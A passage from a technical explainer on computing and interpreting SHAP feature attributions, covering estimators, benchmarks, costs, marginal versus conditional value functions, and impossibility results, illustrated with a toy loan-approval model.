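In the loan example, the job contributes 0.25 in one order and 0.5 in the other for the applicant (1,1), so a single order misses the true value of 0.375 by 0.125. The mean of 100 random orders typically misses it by about 0.0125, and halving that error takes 400 orders. The error shrinks at the same rate in other cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the estimator as unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero over many runs, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of orders.

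Revealing 30 features one at a time, in any order, produces 31 coalitions, from no features known to all features known. The first and last coalitions are the same for every order, so a new order needs only 29 new coalition values, and it gives one new contribution for each feature.

### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee proposed a different estimator, Kernel SHAP, which finds all the shares at once by regression. It uses the additive function $g$ from the start of their theory, which predicts a coalition's value by adding the shares of its features to a starting value. The procedure has three steps:

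1. Draw a number of coalitions at random.
2. Compute each coalition's value as before, by filling in the unknown features from the background data and averaging the model's outputs.
3. Find the shares that make $g$ match these values as closely as possible, by a weighted linear regression on the on-off switches.

An earlier method called LIME also fits a linear function to a model's outputs around one input, but it chooses the regression weights by rule of thumb, and the result generally differs from the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression over all coalitions gives exactly the Shapley values if each coalition $S$ has the weight

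$$\pi(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

This formula is the Shapley kernel. With four features, it gives these weights:

| Coalition size | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3/(4·1·3) = 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 3/(6·2·2) = 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 3/(4·3·1) = 0.25 | 1 |

The denominator is zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. In practice, this means that the starting value must equal the value of the empty coalition, and the shares must add up to the prediction minus the starting value.

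We can check the theorem on the loan model. With two features, each coalition of one feature has a weight of 0.5. Knowing only the job raises the value from 0.25 to 0.5, which would give the job a share of 0.25. Knowing only the savings would likewise give savings a share of 0.25. These shares add up to 0.5, but they must add up to 0.75. Because the weights are equal, the regression splits the remaining 0.25 equally, and each feature gets 0.375.

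If the regression uses only a sample of coalitions, the shares are estimates, but the constraints still make them add up to the prediction, even when every share is wrong. An analyst therefore can't detect sampling error by checking the sum.

### What one explanation costs

The time needed to compute a sampled explanation is roughly the number of coalitions times the number of background rows times the time for one model call. If a bank explains a model with 30 features using 2,000 coalitions and 100 background rows, it needs 200,000 model runs. At a million runs per second, that takes 0.2 seconds, compared with about 30 hours for exact enumeration. Explaining the model's output for a million applicants would take a little over two days on the same computer.

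Now suppose the model is a large language model, the features are the words of a prompt, and each call takes one second. A neutral mask usually replaces the absent words, so each coalition needs one call instead of 100. An explanation that uses 2,000 coalitions still takes 33 minutes, and a million such explanations would take 63 years if the calls ran one after another. Replacing the background rows with a single mask also changes the quantity being estimated, because the mask acts as a single baseline.

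### The first efficiency tests

Lundberg and Lee compared Kernel SHAP with LIME and an older sampling method on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. For one feature of one input in each tree, they repeated the estimate 200 times at each number of model runs and plotted the spread. Kernel SHAP needed fewer runs than the sampling method to reach a given accuracy, and LIME's estimates could converge to values clearly different from the Shapley values.

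Part of the gain came from the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero. It suits a tree that uses only 3 of 100 features, but may help less with other models. The older sampling method also estimated each feature separately, so it did not share coalition values between features. The experiment gave good reason to try regression, but two trees are too few to tell how much it saves in general.

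### Using the structure of the model

TreeSHAP does not need to sample coalitions. In the version for marginal SHAP values with a single background row as the baseline, the known features take the applicant's values and the others take the baseline's. For any leaf of the tree, let $a$ be the number of features on its path for which only the applicant's value leads to the leaf, and $b$ the number for which only the baseline's value does. If neither value of some feature leads to the leaf, it can't be reached. Otherwise, the model reaches the leaf exactly when all the $a$ features are known and none of the $b$ features are.

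The Shapley values then follow from counting the orders in which features can join. One of the $a$ features adds the leaf's value if it joins after the other $a-1$ but before all $b$, which happens in a fraction $(a-1)!\,b!/(a+b)!$ of the orders. One of the $b$ features removes the leaf's value if it joins after all $a$ but before the other $b-1$, which happens in a fraction $a!\,(b-1)!/(a+b)!$ of the orders. In the loan model with the baseline (0,0), only the applicant's values lead to the approving leaf, so $a=2$, $b=0$, and each feature's Shapley value is 1/2, as in the first section.

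TreeSHAP adds up these terms over leaves and trees and averages over background rows. An ensemble of 500 trees with 32 leaves each and 100 background rows has 1.6 million combinations of leaf and row. Kernel SHAP with 200,000 runs of the ensemble would need 100 million tree evaluations and return only an estimate. TreeSHAP needs no training, but it works only for trees and requires access to their structure.

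Models that multiply one factor per feature have another shortcut, and the loan model, $x_1 \cdot x_2$, is one of them. Imagine that each feature is known with probability $t$. The expected factor for savings is then $0.5 + 0.5t$, since it is 1 when known and 0.5 on average otherwise. Learning about the job raises its own factor by 0.5, so its average contribution over all $t$ is

$$\phi_{\text{job}} = 0.5\int_0^1 (0.5+0.5t)\,dt = 0.375$$

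With $M$ features, the function under the integral is a polynomial of degree $M-1$, which a standard numerical rule integrates exactly using about $M/2$ points. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) notes that fewer points can give a highly accurate result, and uses tests with 50 to 1,000 features to find how many are needed to keep the largest error to one in a million. The method can therefore handle a thousand features when the model has this form, but most neural networks do not.

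For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed Deep SHAP, which builds on an earlier method called DeepLIFT. It splits the network into simple parts whose SHAP values have known formulas, such as weighted sums, maximum operations and activation functions with one input. For each part, it calculates a multiplier by dividing an input's SHAP value by that input's distance from its reference value. It then passes the multipliers backwards through the network by the chain rule, much as training does. This takes about as much computation as a few model runs, regardless of the number of coalitions.

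Chaining the parts together in this way treats the network as if it were linear and assumes independent features. For example, the loan model can be written as a small network that computes job + savings − 1 and replaces negative results with 0. With the average applicant, (0.5, 0.5), as the reference, the network returns 0 for the reference and 1 for (1,1), so the multipliers give job and savings 0.5 each instead of 0.375. The error arises because the output for the average applicant is 0, while the average output is 0.25. Using each of the four possible applicants as a reference and averaging the results gives the correct 0.375 here, but requires one backward pass per reference. In deeper networks, this correction may not remove the whole error.

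### Recent benchmarks of sampling methods

Sampling remains the main option for models without a usable structure. Newer methods try to produce more accurate estimates from the same number of queries, where each query evaluates one coalition. In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) compared 11 estimators on eight prediction tasks, with 30 predictions per task and about 100 queries per feature. They checked the estimates against exact Shapley values, computed either by evaluating all coalitions or with TreeSHAP.

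The table gives typical errors for five of the tasks, calculated by taking the square root of each reported mean squared error. The tasks have different output scales, so only errors in the same row are comparable. DistilBERT is a small language model that classifies film reviews, and ViT is an image classifier. The other three models are boosted trees.

| Model or dataset | Features | Queries | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | Tree proxy | RegressionMSR | FFD-RD | OddSHAP |
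|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 1,440 | 0.025 | 0.0088 | 0.019 | 0.0056 | 0.040 | 0.0068 |
| ViT | 16 | 1,705 | 0.011 | 0.0059 | 0.0068 | 0.0032 | 0.023 | 0.0036 |
| Cancer | 30 | 2,281 | 0.010 | 0.0057 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.0008 | 0.0020 |
| NHANES (health) | 79 | 5,864 | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.026 | 0.015 | – | 0.0076 |
| Crime | 101 | 11,126 | 1.6 | 0.87 | 2.3 | 0.75 | – | 0.36 |

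LeverageSHAP is an improved version of Kernel SHAP that samples every coalition size equally often. On DistilBERT, its mean squared error is about one-eighth that of permutation sampling. Permutation sampling would need about eight times as many queries to match that error, because its variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled.

The tree proxy fits boosted trees to the sampled coalition values and returns the trees' SHAP values, which are easy to compute. This reduces random variation but introduces bias. If the trees cannot reproduce the value function, the error may persist however many queries the analyst adds. RegressionMSR also starts by fitting trees, then uses sampling to estimate the SHAP values of what the trees missed. This correction removes the bias, and if the trees fit well, the sampling adds little random variation. The correction helped in all five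 tasks in the table.

FFD-RD assumes there are no interactions among five or more features. It has by far the smallest error on the cancer data and the largest errors in the table on DistilBERT and ViT. Fumagalli and colleagues attribute this difference to such interactions, which are negligible in most of their tree models but strong in the two neural networks. The number of queries FFD-RD needs also grows with the square of the number of features, which makes it less practical for large inputs.

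Their own method, OddSHAP, builds on an older technique that queries each coalition together with its complement, the features it leaves out. The value function can be split into an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which has opposite signs for the two. Shapley values depend only on the odd part. In the loan example, the even part is 0.625 for the empty and full coalitions and 0.5 for the other two. Adding the job changes the even part by −0.125 when the job joins first and by +0.125 when it joins second, so the changes cancel in the job's Shapley value. Pairing helps because it lets the regression separate out the even part. OddSHAP then fits only odd interaction terms, which it selects using boosted trees.

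OddSHAP had the best average rank in the benchmark, though RegressionMSR did slightly better on both neural networks. Six of the eight tasks used boosted trees, two of those on synthetic data, and the other two used neural networks with at most 16 features. With few queries, OddSHAP falls back on the tree proxy and loses its advantage. Pairing reduced the error in all the direct comparisons that Fumagalli and colleagues made, but it is not guaranteed to help because it halves the number of independent draws.

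*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), which introduced the correction, reports a mean error 390 times lower than that of the best earlier estimator at 40 queries per feature. That figure is an average over a family of values related to the Shapley value. For Shapley values alone, Fumagalli and colleagues found that RegressionMSR's mean squared error ranged from about 26 times lower than LeverageSHAP's to nine times higher, depending on the task.

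*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also tests how to allocate a fixed number of queries. Its method, EASE, uses 20 percent of them to identify the coalition sizes that its simple approximation predicts badly, then samples those sizes more often. On six tasks with 16 to 101 players and up to 200 queries per player, EASE had the lowest error over most of the range. Four tasks involved explaining individual predictions, and in the other two the players were sources of training data. As with OddSHAP, the method's developers ran the test themselves.

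In their theory, the standard error formulas for Kernel SHAP become reliable once the number of queries is of the order of $n\log^4 n$, where $n$ is the number of features. For LeverageSHAP, the order is $n\log^2 n$. The theory does not specify the constants, so a bank cannot use it to choose an exact number of queries. But both expressions grow far more slowly than $2^n$, and the benchmarks are consistent with this. With 101 features, about 11,000 queries gave usable estimates, so a hundred features are manageable if each query takes little computation.

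Liu and colleagues also found that model evaluation took most of the running time on the three tasks they timed, while choosing coalitions and fitting the approximation added little. OddSHAP has more overhead because the time for its regression grows with the cube of the number of queries. Above 10,000 queries, the regression accounts for nearly all of OddSHAP's running time on the fast models in the benchmark. With a simulated model that takes a second per query, it accounts for very little.

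### When each query is expensive

Measured times for Kernel SHAP vary widely, mostly because some models take much longer to query than others. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) reports 0.026 seconds per time series at 50 queries. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) applied Kernel SHAP to an optimiser that recommends settings for an industrial grinding machine. An explanation took 20.5 seconds with 10 samples, 38.1 with 100 and 362.9 with 1,000.

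The same paper instead uses the optimiser's gradients, which describe how the recommendation responds to small changes in each input, and reports a speedup of more than 40 times over Kernel SHAP with 1,000 samples. However, the paper also describes about 100 samples as enough to reduce the variance, and the speedup over Kernel SHAP with 100 samples would be only about fourfold. Gradient methods also need access to the model's internals, which companies that sell language models through an online interface rarely give.

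*Rule of Thumb* (2026) timed SHAP on a language model that predicts the outcomes of court cases, using a computer without a graphics processor. SHAP took 1,320 seconds per explanation on average. The paper's own method took 1,160 seconds for the first explanation and less than 0.1 milliseconds for each one after that. The paper describes SHAP as 13 million times slower, but that ratio leaves out the first explanation. Averaged over all 101 cases, the new method took about 11.5 seconds per case, which makes SHAP about 115 times slower. Someone who wants to explain only one case would save about 160 seconds by switching methods. A graphics processor would shorten the SHAP times.

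Researchers who study language models often accept rough estimates to limit the number of calls. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) measured how 100 adjectives in a prompt affected the answers of five models. It used 200 coalitions for each of 285 questions, or 57,000 calls per model, and follow-up experiments brought the total to about 1,425,000. Two hundred coalitions give only two observations for each of the 100 unknown shares. This was enough for the study's aim of detecting the adjectives with the largest effects across all the questions, but it would be a weak basis for explaining a single answer.

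Running calls in parallel shortens the wait, but the user still pays for each one. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) reports about 84,300 requests to Google's Gemini models in roughly 2.2 hours, or more than ten per second.

Language models add a further source of error because they often generate text partly at random, so the same coalition can have a different value each time. *llmSHAP* (2025) compares two ways of handling this. One is to store the first output for each coalition and reuse it, which reduces the number of calls and preserves the Shapley properties but hides the variation in the model's outputs. The other is to query each coalition several times and average the results. This gives more stable shares but multiplies the number of calls, and the shares may no longer add up exactly to the value of a newly generated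 output.

### Long texts

The DistilBERT benchmark above used film review excerpts of 14 tokens (words or parts of words), though a full review can have hundreds of words. The excerpts were this short because exact SHAP values take 16,384 queries for 14 tokens and would take over a billion for 30, and neural networks have no equivalent of TreeSHAP to compute the exact values. The measured errors for language models therefore come from very short inputs, and nobody can check an estimate for a full page in the same way.

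Studies of longer texts therefore use other measures. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) used reviews and paragraphs of 256 to 512 words and measured faithfulness, which it defines as how well an explanation predicts the model's output when random words are masked. The method fits boosted trees to the outputs for masked texts and extracts the most important interactions between words.

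The tests used 2 to 8 times $n\log_2 n$ queries, where $n$ is the number of features. For 512 words, this is about 9,200 to 36,900 queries per explanation, which would take between two and a half and ten hours at one second each. *SPEX* (2025) introduced an earlier method whose sample count grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, provided that a small number of interactions determine the output. The multiplying constant is large, though, and Butler and colleagues estimate that the method needs about 20,000 queries for 100 features. ProxySPEX reached the same faithfulness with about a tenth of the queries. Total time fell by less, about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for a larger model that matches images with captions, because fitting the trees also takes time.

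Butler and colleagues note that SHAP scored below zero on this measure in earlier tests, meaning it predicted the masked outputs worse than a constant would have. Even exact SHAP values could do badly on such a test, because masking words at random leaves about half of a long text visible nearly every time, while the Shapley kernel gives the most weight to coalitions that are almost empty or almost full. The result therefore doesn't show that the estimated SHAP values were inaccurate, but it does suggest that SHAP values are poor at predicting what happens when someone removes half of a text.

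### An explanation for every prediction

If a company has to explain every prediction, the total computation can be large even when each explanation is quick. An amortised method trains a neural network once to output SHAP values. FastSHAP, a well-known example, uses the same regression objective as Kernel SHAP. During training, it samples inputs and coalitions of features, compares the sum of the predicted SHAP values in each coalition with the coalition's value, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. After training, each explanation takes a single pass through the network and no queries to the model being explained.

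*Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the gain with Adult, a census dataset with 13 features. SHEAR speeds up the calculation for each person separately, and CoRTX is an amortised method.

| Method | Seconds per explanation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 5.85 | – |
| SHAP with 4,000 permutations | 0.99 | 0.0021 |
| SHEAR | 0.014 | 0.0019 |
| CoRTX | 0.00015 | 0.007 |

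At these speeds, a million explanations would take more than 11 days with ordinary SHAP, about four hours with SHEAR and two and a half minutes with CoRTX. The CoRTX time excludes training, and its error is more than three times as large. For a company that can wait overnight, SHEAR looks like the better choice on this dataset. CoRTX makes more sense if the explanation has to appear with the prediction.

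Training FastSHAP for language models can take a lot of time and memory. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) trained it to explain a model based on BERT, an older language model. The graphics processor had to hold both the model and the explainer, which left room for only one text at a time and 32 coalitions per text. Training was unstable and took three days on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor. If an ordinary explanation took 10 seconds on the same machine, FastSHAP would save time only after about 26,000 texts. The paper used FastSHAP as a baseline for a competing amortised method, so specialists might have got better results, but they would have faced the same memory limit.

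A model can also be built to produce its own explanations. Sena and Azevedo (2026), in *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models*, trained ShapPFN on 256,000 artificial datasets so that it can make predictions for a new table without further training. It outputs a share for each feature and adds the shares up to get its prediction. An extra term in training pushes the shares towards marginal SHAP values. In tests with 50 rows from each of 14 datasets and 150 background rows, Kernel SHAP took 610 seconds on average and ShapPFN took 0.06 seconds. The two sets of values agreed closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 (1 would be perfect agreement). Without the extra training term, $R^2$ fell to 0.18, so an additive structure alone does not make the shares match SHAP values.

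ShapPFN predicted about as well as a similar model that doesn't produce explanations, but somewhat worse than the leading model of its type. The comparison of SHAP values covers only datasets with at most 11 columns, because Kernel SHAP took too long on larger ones. Computing exact values at that size requires at most about 2,000 coalitions, so Sena and Azevedo could have compared ShapPFN's values with exact ones instead of Kernel SHAP's estimates. ShapPFN explains only its own predictions, so a bank would have to replace its existing model with ShapPFN to get these explanations.

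Errors in amortised explanations are also harder to detect for individual applicants. An analyst who doubts a sampled estimate can add queries until it stabilises, but running a trained explainer again gives the same result. The explainer's average error over a test set does not show how wrong it is for one person. A lender could check a small share of cases with Kernel SHAP, which adds little to the total computation. If the lender's model is an ensemble of boosted trees and the lender wants marginal SHAP values, TreeSHAP makes both the explainer and the checks unnecessary.

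## Arguments and proofs about unrealistic inputs in SHAP

Better sampling makes marginal SHAP values more precise, but it doesn't make the inputs behind them more realistic, since they still combine values from different people. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example using a network trained on US census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The known feature might be a marital status of "never married", and the value drawn for relationship might be "husband", which is an impossible combination. No such person appeared in the training data, but the network's output for one goes into the explanation, even if the population has not changed since training.

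Conditional SHAP avoids the problem by drawing the relationship value only from people who have never married, but this also changes what a feature's share means.

### A model that uses one of two identical features

The difference appears in a model with two yes-or-no features that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Suppose $x_1$ records whether a loan applicant has a job and $x_2$ whether they receive payslips. In the data, $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, so the only applicants are (0,0) and (1,1), which are equally likely. The table shows the coalition values for the applicant (1,1).

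| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The two functions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Marginal SHAP then draws $x_1$ without regard to $x_2$. Half of its inputs are (0,1), an applicant with payslips and no job, so the average output is 0.5. Conditional SHAP draws $x_1$ only from applicants with payslips, who all have jobs, so the average is 1.

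Under the marginal function, $x_1$ adds 0.5 whichever feature joins first and $x_2$ adds nothing, so their SHAP values are 0.5 and 0. Under the conditional function, the first feature to join adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing, so each has a SHAP value of 0.25. Conditional SHAP therefore assigns half of the effect to payslips ($x_2$), although the model never uses them.

### The case for conditional values

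Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for conditional values in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*. Their most basic argument is that nobody controls what a model does with inputs unlike its training data. The model above returns $x_1$ everywhere, but a neural network trained only on (0,0) and (1,1) could return almost anything for (0,1), and marginal SHAP would treat that output as informative.

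They also argue that models which behave identically on real data should get the same explanation. A model that returns $x_2$ makes the same prediction as ours for every real applicant. Marginal SHAP reverses the two shares for this model, while conditional SHAP again gives 0.25 each. More generally, Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022) showed in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* that changing a model's behaviour where there is little or no data can change both its marginal and conditional attributions.

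On this view, a feature's share should reflect the information it carries, even if the model doesn't use it directly. This can matter when checking for discrimination. If $x_2$ were an applicant's sex and the model instead used $x_1$, a perfect stand-in for it, marginal SHAP would give sex a share of zero.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues tested this reading on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest to predict whether someone had ever taken LSD, using ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. They also trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions of answers and computed Shapley values from the accuracy of these forests. These values agreed with the original forest's conditional values, averaged over the data. Conditional values can therefore indicate, without retraining, which features are useful for prediction, at least when the model is good.

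Another of their experiments used artificial data for which the correct explanation was known. In 99 percent of the examples, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the remaining 1 percent, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An outlier detector separated the two groups perfectly, and a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the largest shares. Marginal SHAP failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors.

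The marginal calculation failed because it created new outliers. If it keeps some readings near 0 and fills in the rest from an example with readings near 1, the combination breaks the usual pattern. The detector may be right to call such an input an outlier, but the explanation then mixes what was unusual about the original example with what the calculation added.

### The case for marginal values

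Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal values using Judea Pearl's causal distinction between observing a value and setting it. A bank clerk who sees that an applicant gets payslips learns that the applicant has a job, but typing a 1 into the payslip field of the bank's program doesn't change the job field.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, restate the argument by distinguishing real-world features, which can influence one another, from the model's input fields, which can't. SHAP measures what happens to the output when some input fields are held fixed, so the other fields should keep their ordinary distribution. This gives the marginal value function, which is also called interventional for this reason.

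Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal calculation, which Lundberg and Lee had suggested only as an approximation, gives the right quantity. They also conclude that attempts to "improve" SHAP by estimating conditional values more closely are flawed. The payslip example supports them if the question is what the program computes. A developer who wants to know whether the payslip field can be deleted needs the answer 0 and would be misled by 0.25.

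Sundararajan and Najmi object that conditional values are very sensitive to sparse data. Suppose a bank records 30 features so precisely that no two past applicants share a value on any of them. If an analyst estimates conditional values by averaging over matching rows, knowing any one feature leaves only the applicant's own row, so the average is the applicant's prediction. The first feature added therefore gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders gives every feature one-thirtieth of the credit, including any feature the model ignores. This objection applies to one way of estimating conditional values, but the alternatives need a second model to fill the gaps between rows.

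Researchers have not settled on one value function. The marginal one may be the most common, but *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. Much of the dispute seems to come from people asking different questions. Marginal values suit someone who wants to know which inputs the program uses, provided the program gives sensible outputs for unrealistic combinations of inputs, while conditional values suit someone who wants to know which facts about a person predict the output.

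### Adding causal knowledge

Neither function accounts for which real-world features cause which. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye and colleagues keep the conditional function but average only over orders in which known causes join before their effects. If having a job causes someone to receive payslips, $x_1$ always joins first, and the shares become 0.5 and 0. If the causation ran the other way, the shares would be 0 and 0.5, even though the model uses only $x_1$.

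In the census data experiment, age, sex, native country and race had to join before the other features, such as marital status and education. Sex received a fairly small share of the credit under ordinary conditional SHAP, but the largest share of any feature under the asymmetric version. This is because sex predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, and under the asymmetric version those features no longer receive part of the credit for information that sex already provides.

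*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead computes what would happen if someone set the known features and let their effects follow, and it splits each feature's share into a direct and an indirect part. In the payslip example, if the job causes the payslips, the job gets 0.5 and the payslips get 0. If payslips caused the job, setting either feature to 1 would guarantee an output of 1, and each would get 0.25. The data are the same in both cases, so an analyst has to learn the causal direction from another source. Asymmetric values can at least use partial knowledge, such as a single known cause.

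### Estimating conditional values with a second model

When the data consisted of ten yes-or-no survey answers, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues could look up the respondents who matched on the known features. Matching rarely works for features such as income and age, so they developed two methods that train a second model.

One generative imputer, a model that fills in missing features with plausible values, is a variational autoencoder with an extra encoder. The extra encoder receives only the known features, with −1 in place of the others, and learns to produce codes similar to those the ordinary encoder produces from the complete input. To value a coalition, the analyst encodes the known features, draws some codes, decodes each into a complete input, and averages the model's outputs for those inputs.

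The other method skips the imputation. A surrogate model $g$ takes the masked input $x_S$ and tries to predict the original model's output for the complete input. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,S}\,\bigl(f(x)-g(x_S)\bigr)^2$$

Predicting the mean minimizes expected squared error, so a perfect surrogate returns exactly the conditional value. The table shows each method's squared error on test data, with the marginal calculation for comparison.

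| Data | Marginal | Generative imputer | Surrogate | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug survey | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone (age of shellfish) | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

Even a perfect method has some error here, because the known features don't fully determine the output. A method's error above this minimum is its mean squared distance from the true conditional values. On the drug survey, this excess is 0.0005 for the surrogate and 0.0100 for the imputer. The square roots show that the surrogate's coalition values were typically off by about 0.02 and the imputer's by about 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the other three datasets, the gap between the two methods implies that the imputer was typically off by at least 0.07 to 0.12.

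The surrogate also gave more consistent results when Frye and colleagues repeated the training, and it needed about a tenth as many model evaluations. But each surrogate works for only one model. A bank that tries out 20 models on the same data could use one imputer for all of them, but would need 20 surrogates.

Yeh and colleagues point out weaknesses in both the surrogate and the imputer. They prove that the surrogate with the lowest training error reproduces the averages over matching rows. A network flexible enough to reach that minimum would bring back the problem of sparse data, in which every feature gets the same share. Analysts limit the network's flexibility to prevent this, but the explanation then depends partly on how strict the limit is. The imputer's decoder produces a whole new input, including new values for the features that should have stayed fixed, so an analyst who asks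 for applicants with payslips may get some without them.

Feature attributions can therefore depend on a generative model and inherit its errors, as some counterfactuals do. Suppose an imputer for the payslip example has learned that $x_2$ matches $x_1$ only 90 percent of the time. The value of the coalition containing only $x_2$ then falls from 1 to 0.9, and the SHAP values change from 0.25 each to 0.30 and 0.20. If the imputer has learned nothing about the relationship between the two features, the SHAP values become 0.5 and 0, the marginal values. They sum to 0.5 in every case, so checking the sum won't reveal a bad imputer, just as it won't reveal sampling error.

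### Three compromises

Yeh and colleagues propose a value function that multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

$x_S$ holds the known values and $x'_{\bar S}$ holds a baseline's values for the rest. An impossible combination has a density of zero, so the model's output for it doesn't count. This is provably the only value function that satisfies a list of axioms about both the model and the data, one of which limits the influence of low-density regions. The value function requires an estimate of the density, which comes from a classifier trained to tell real inputs from artificial noise. On images from 50 classes, training the classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for training a surrogate.

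Taufiq and colleagues object that the resulting shares explain $f(x)\,p(x)$ instead of $f(x)$. In their example, two independent features follow standard normal distributions and the model returns $\exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density is proportional to $\exp(-x_1^2/2-x_2^2/2)$, so $x_1$ cancels out of the product and gets a share of zero, although it is the only feature the model uses. An image test by Yeh and colleagues also fits this objection. They removed pixels in order of importance and measured how fast the score fell, with lower numbers meaning a faster fall. Their method did better than single-baseline SHAP when the score was $f(x)\,p(x)$ (0.207 against 0.27), but worse when it was $f(x)$ alone (0.549 against 0.504).

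Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap, which fills in the unknown features as interventional SHAP does, discards every input outside a chosen region $Z$, and averages the model's outputs for the rest. $Z$ would normally be an estimate of the data manifold. If $Z$ excludes never-married husbands, the method never uses the model's output for them.

Discarding inputs brings back some of the dependence on correlations that interventional SHAP was meant to avoid. In the payslip example, $Z$ contains only (0,0) and (1,1). When $x_2$ alone is known to be 1, ManifoldShap discards (0,1) and keeps (1,1), so the value is 1 and each feature gets 0.25, as in conditional SHAP. The effect is weaker when the correlation is imperfect. Taufiq and colleagues tested a model that returns $x_1$ on data where the two features have a correlation of 0.85, using a region meant to hold 99.9 percent of the data.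 The unused feature ranked first for 4 percent of 500 inputs under ManifoldShap, more than 30 percent under conditional SHAP and none under interventional SHAP.

The ManifoldShap paper describes a trade-off in choosing the size of the region to which inputs are restricted. A larger region brings the values closer to interventional SHAP but lets in more unrealistic inputs. The region also has to be estimated, and in one test the paper uses a variational autoencoder to do this. An analyst who chooses ManifoldShap to avoid a generative imputer may therefore still need a generative model to estimate the region.

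In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021), Albini, Long and colleagues keep the marginal value function but change the background data. Their method, CF-SHAP, compares a refused applicant with a set of counterfactuals for that applicant. In their tests, these were the 100 most similar people in the training data who had received the other decision. The explanation also includes an arrow for each feature showing whether the counterfactuals have higher or lower values.

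In the loan example from the first section, where approval requires both a job and savings, the only accepted applicant is (1,1). With (1,1) as the background, the applicant (1,0) gets a share of 0 for the job and −1 for savings, and (0,0) gets −0.5 for each. In both cases, the features with negative shares are the ones that the nearest counterfactual changes.

Albini and colleagues tested CF-SHAP on two loan datasets and one wine-quality dataset. They simulated people who change only the top few features that count against them, in the direction of the explanation's arrows, and measured how far each person had to move to change the decision. Compared with SHAP using each of three ordinary backgrounds, CF-SHAP led to shorter moves more often than longer ones on all three datasets. They acknowledge that real people may respond to explanations very differently.

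Counterfactual backgrounds can still produce unrealistic inputs, because the method combines values from different people. If a refused applicant has never married and the most similar accepted applicant is a husband, some coalitions again produce a never-married husband. Such combinations may be less common because similar people differ on fewer features, but the method doesn't exclude them.

### What attributions can reveal about a model's behaviour

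All these methods change which inputs affect a SHAP value. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what people can infer from the values. A user may want to know how a model behaves near one input, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise a credit score, or whether a medical model's output would change if a watermark on an X-ray looked different.

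Their theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if it has local accuracy, with the average output over the background as the starting value. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the share it would get if its own function were the whole model. Marginal SHAP has both properties. Conditional SHAP is not linear in this sense. In the payslip example, the model's function of $x_2$ is zero, but $x_2$ gets 0.25.

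The theorem also makes two assumptions about the setting:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and some of the background data lie outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

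Now take any two behaviours that a user might want to tell apart, such as a score that rises with income and one that falls. Suppose the user decides between them by looking only at the attribution. Let specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity the lowest over all models with the second. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

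$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the attribution has a better guarantee than guessing.

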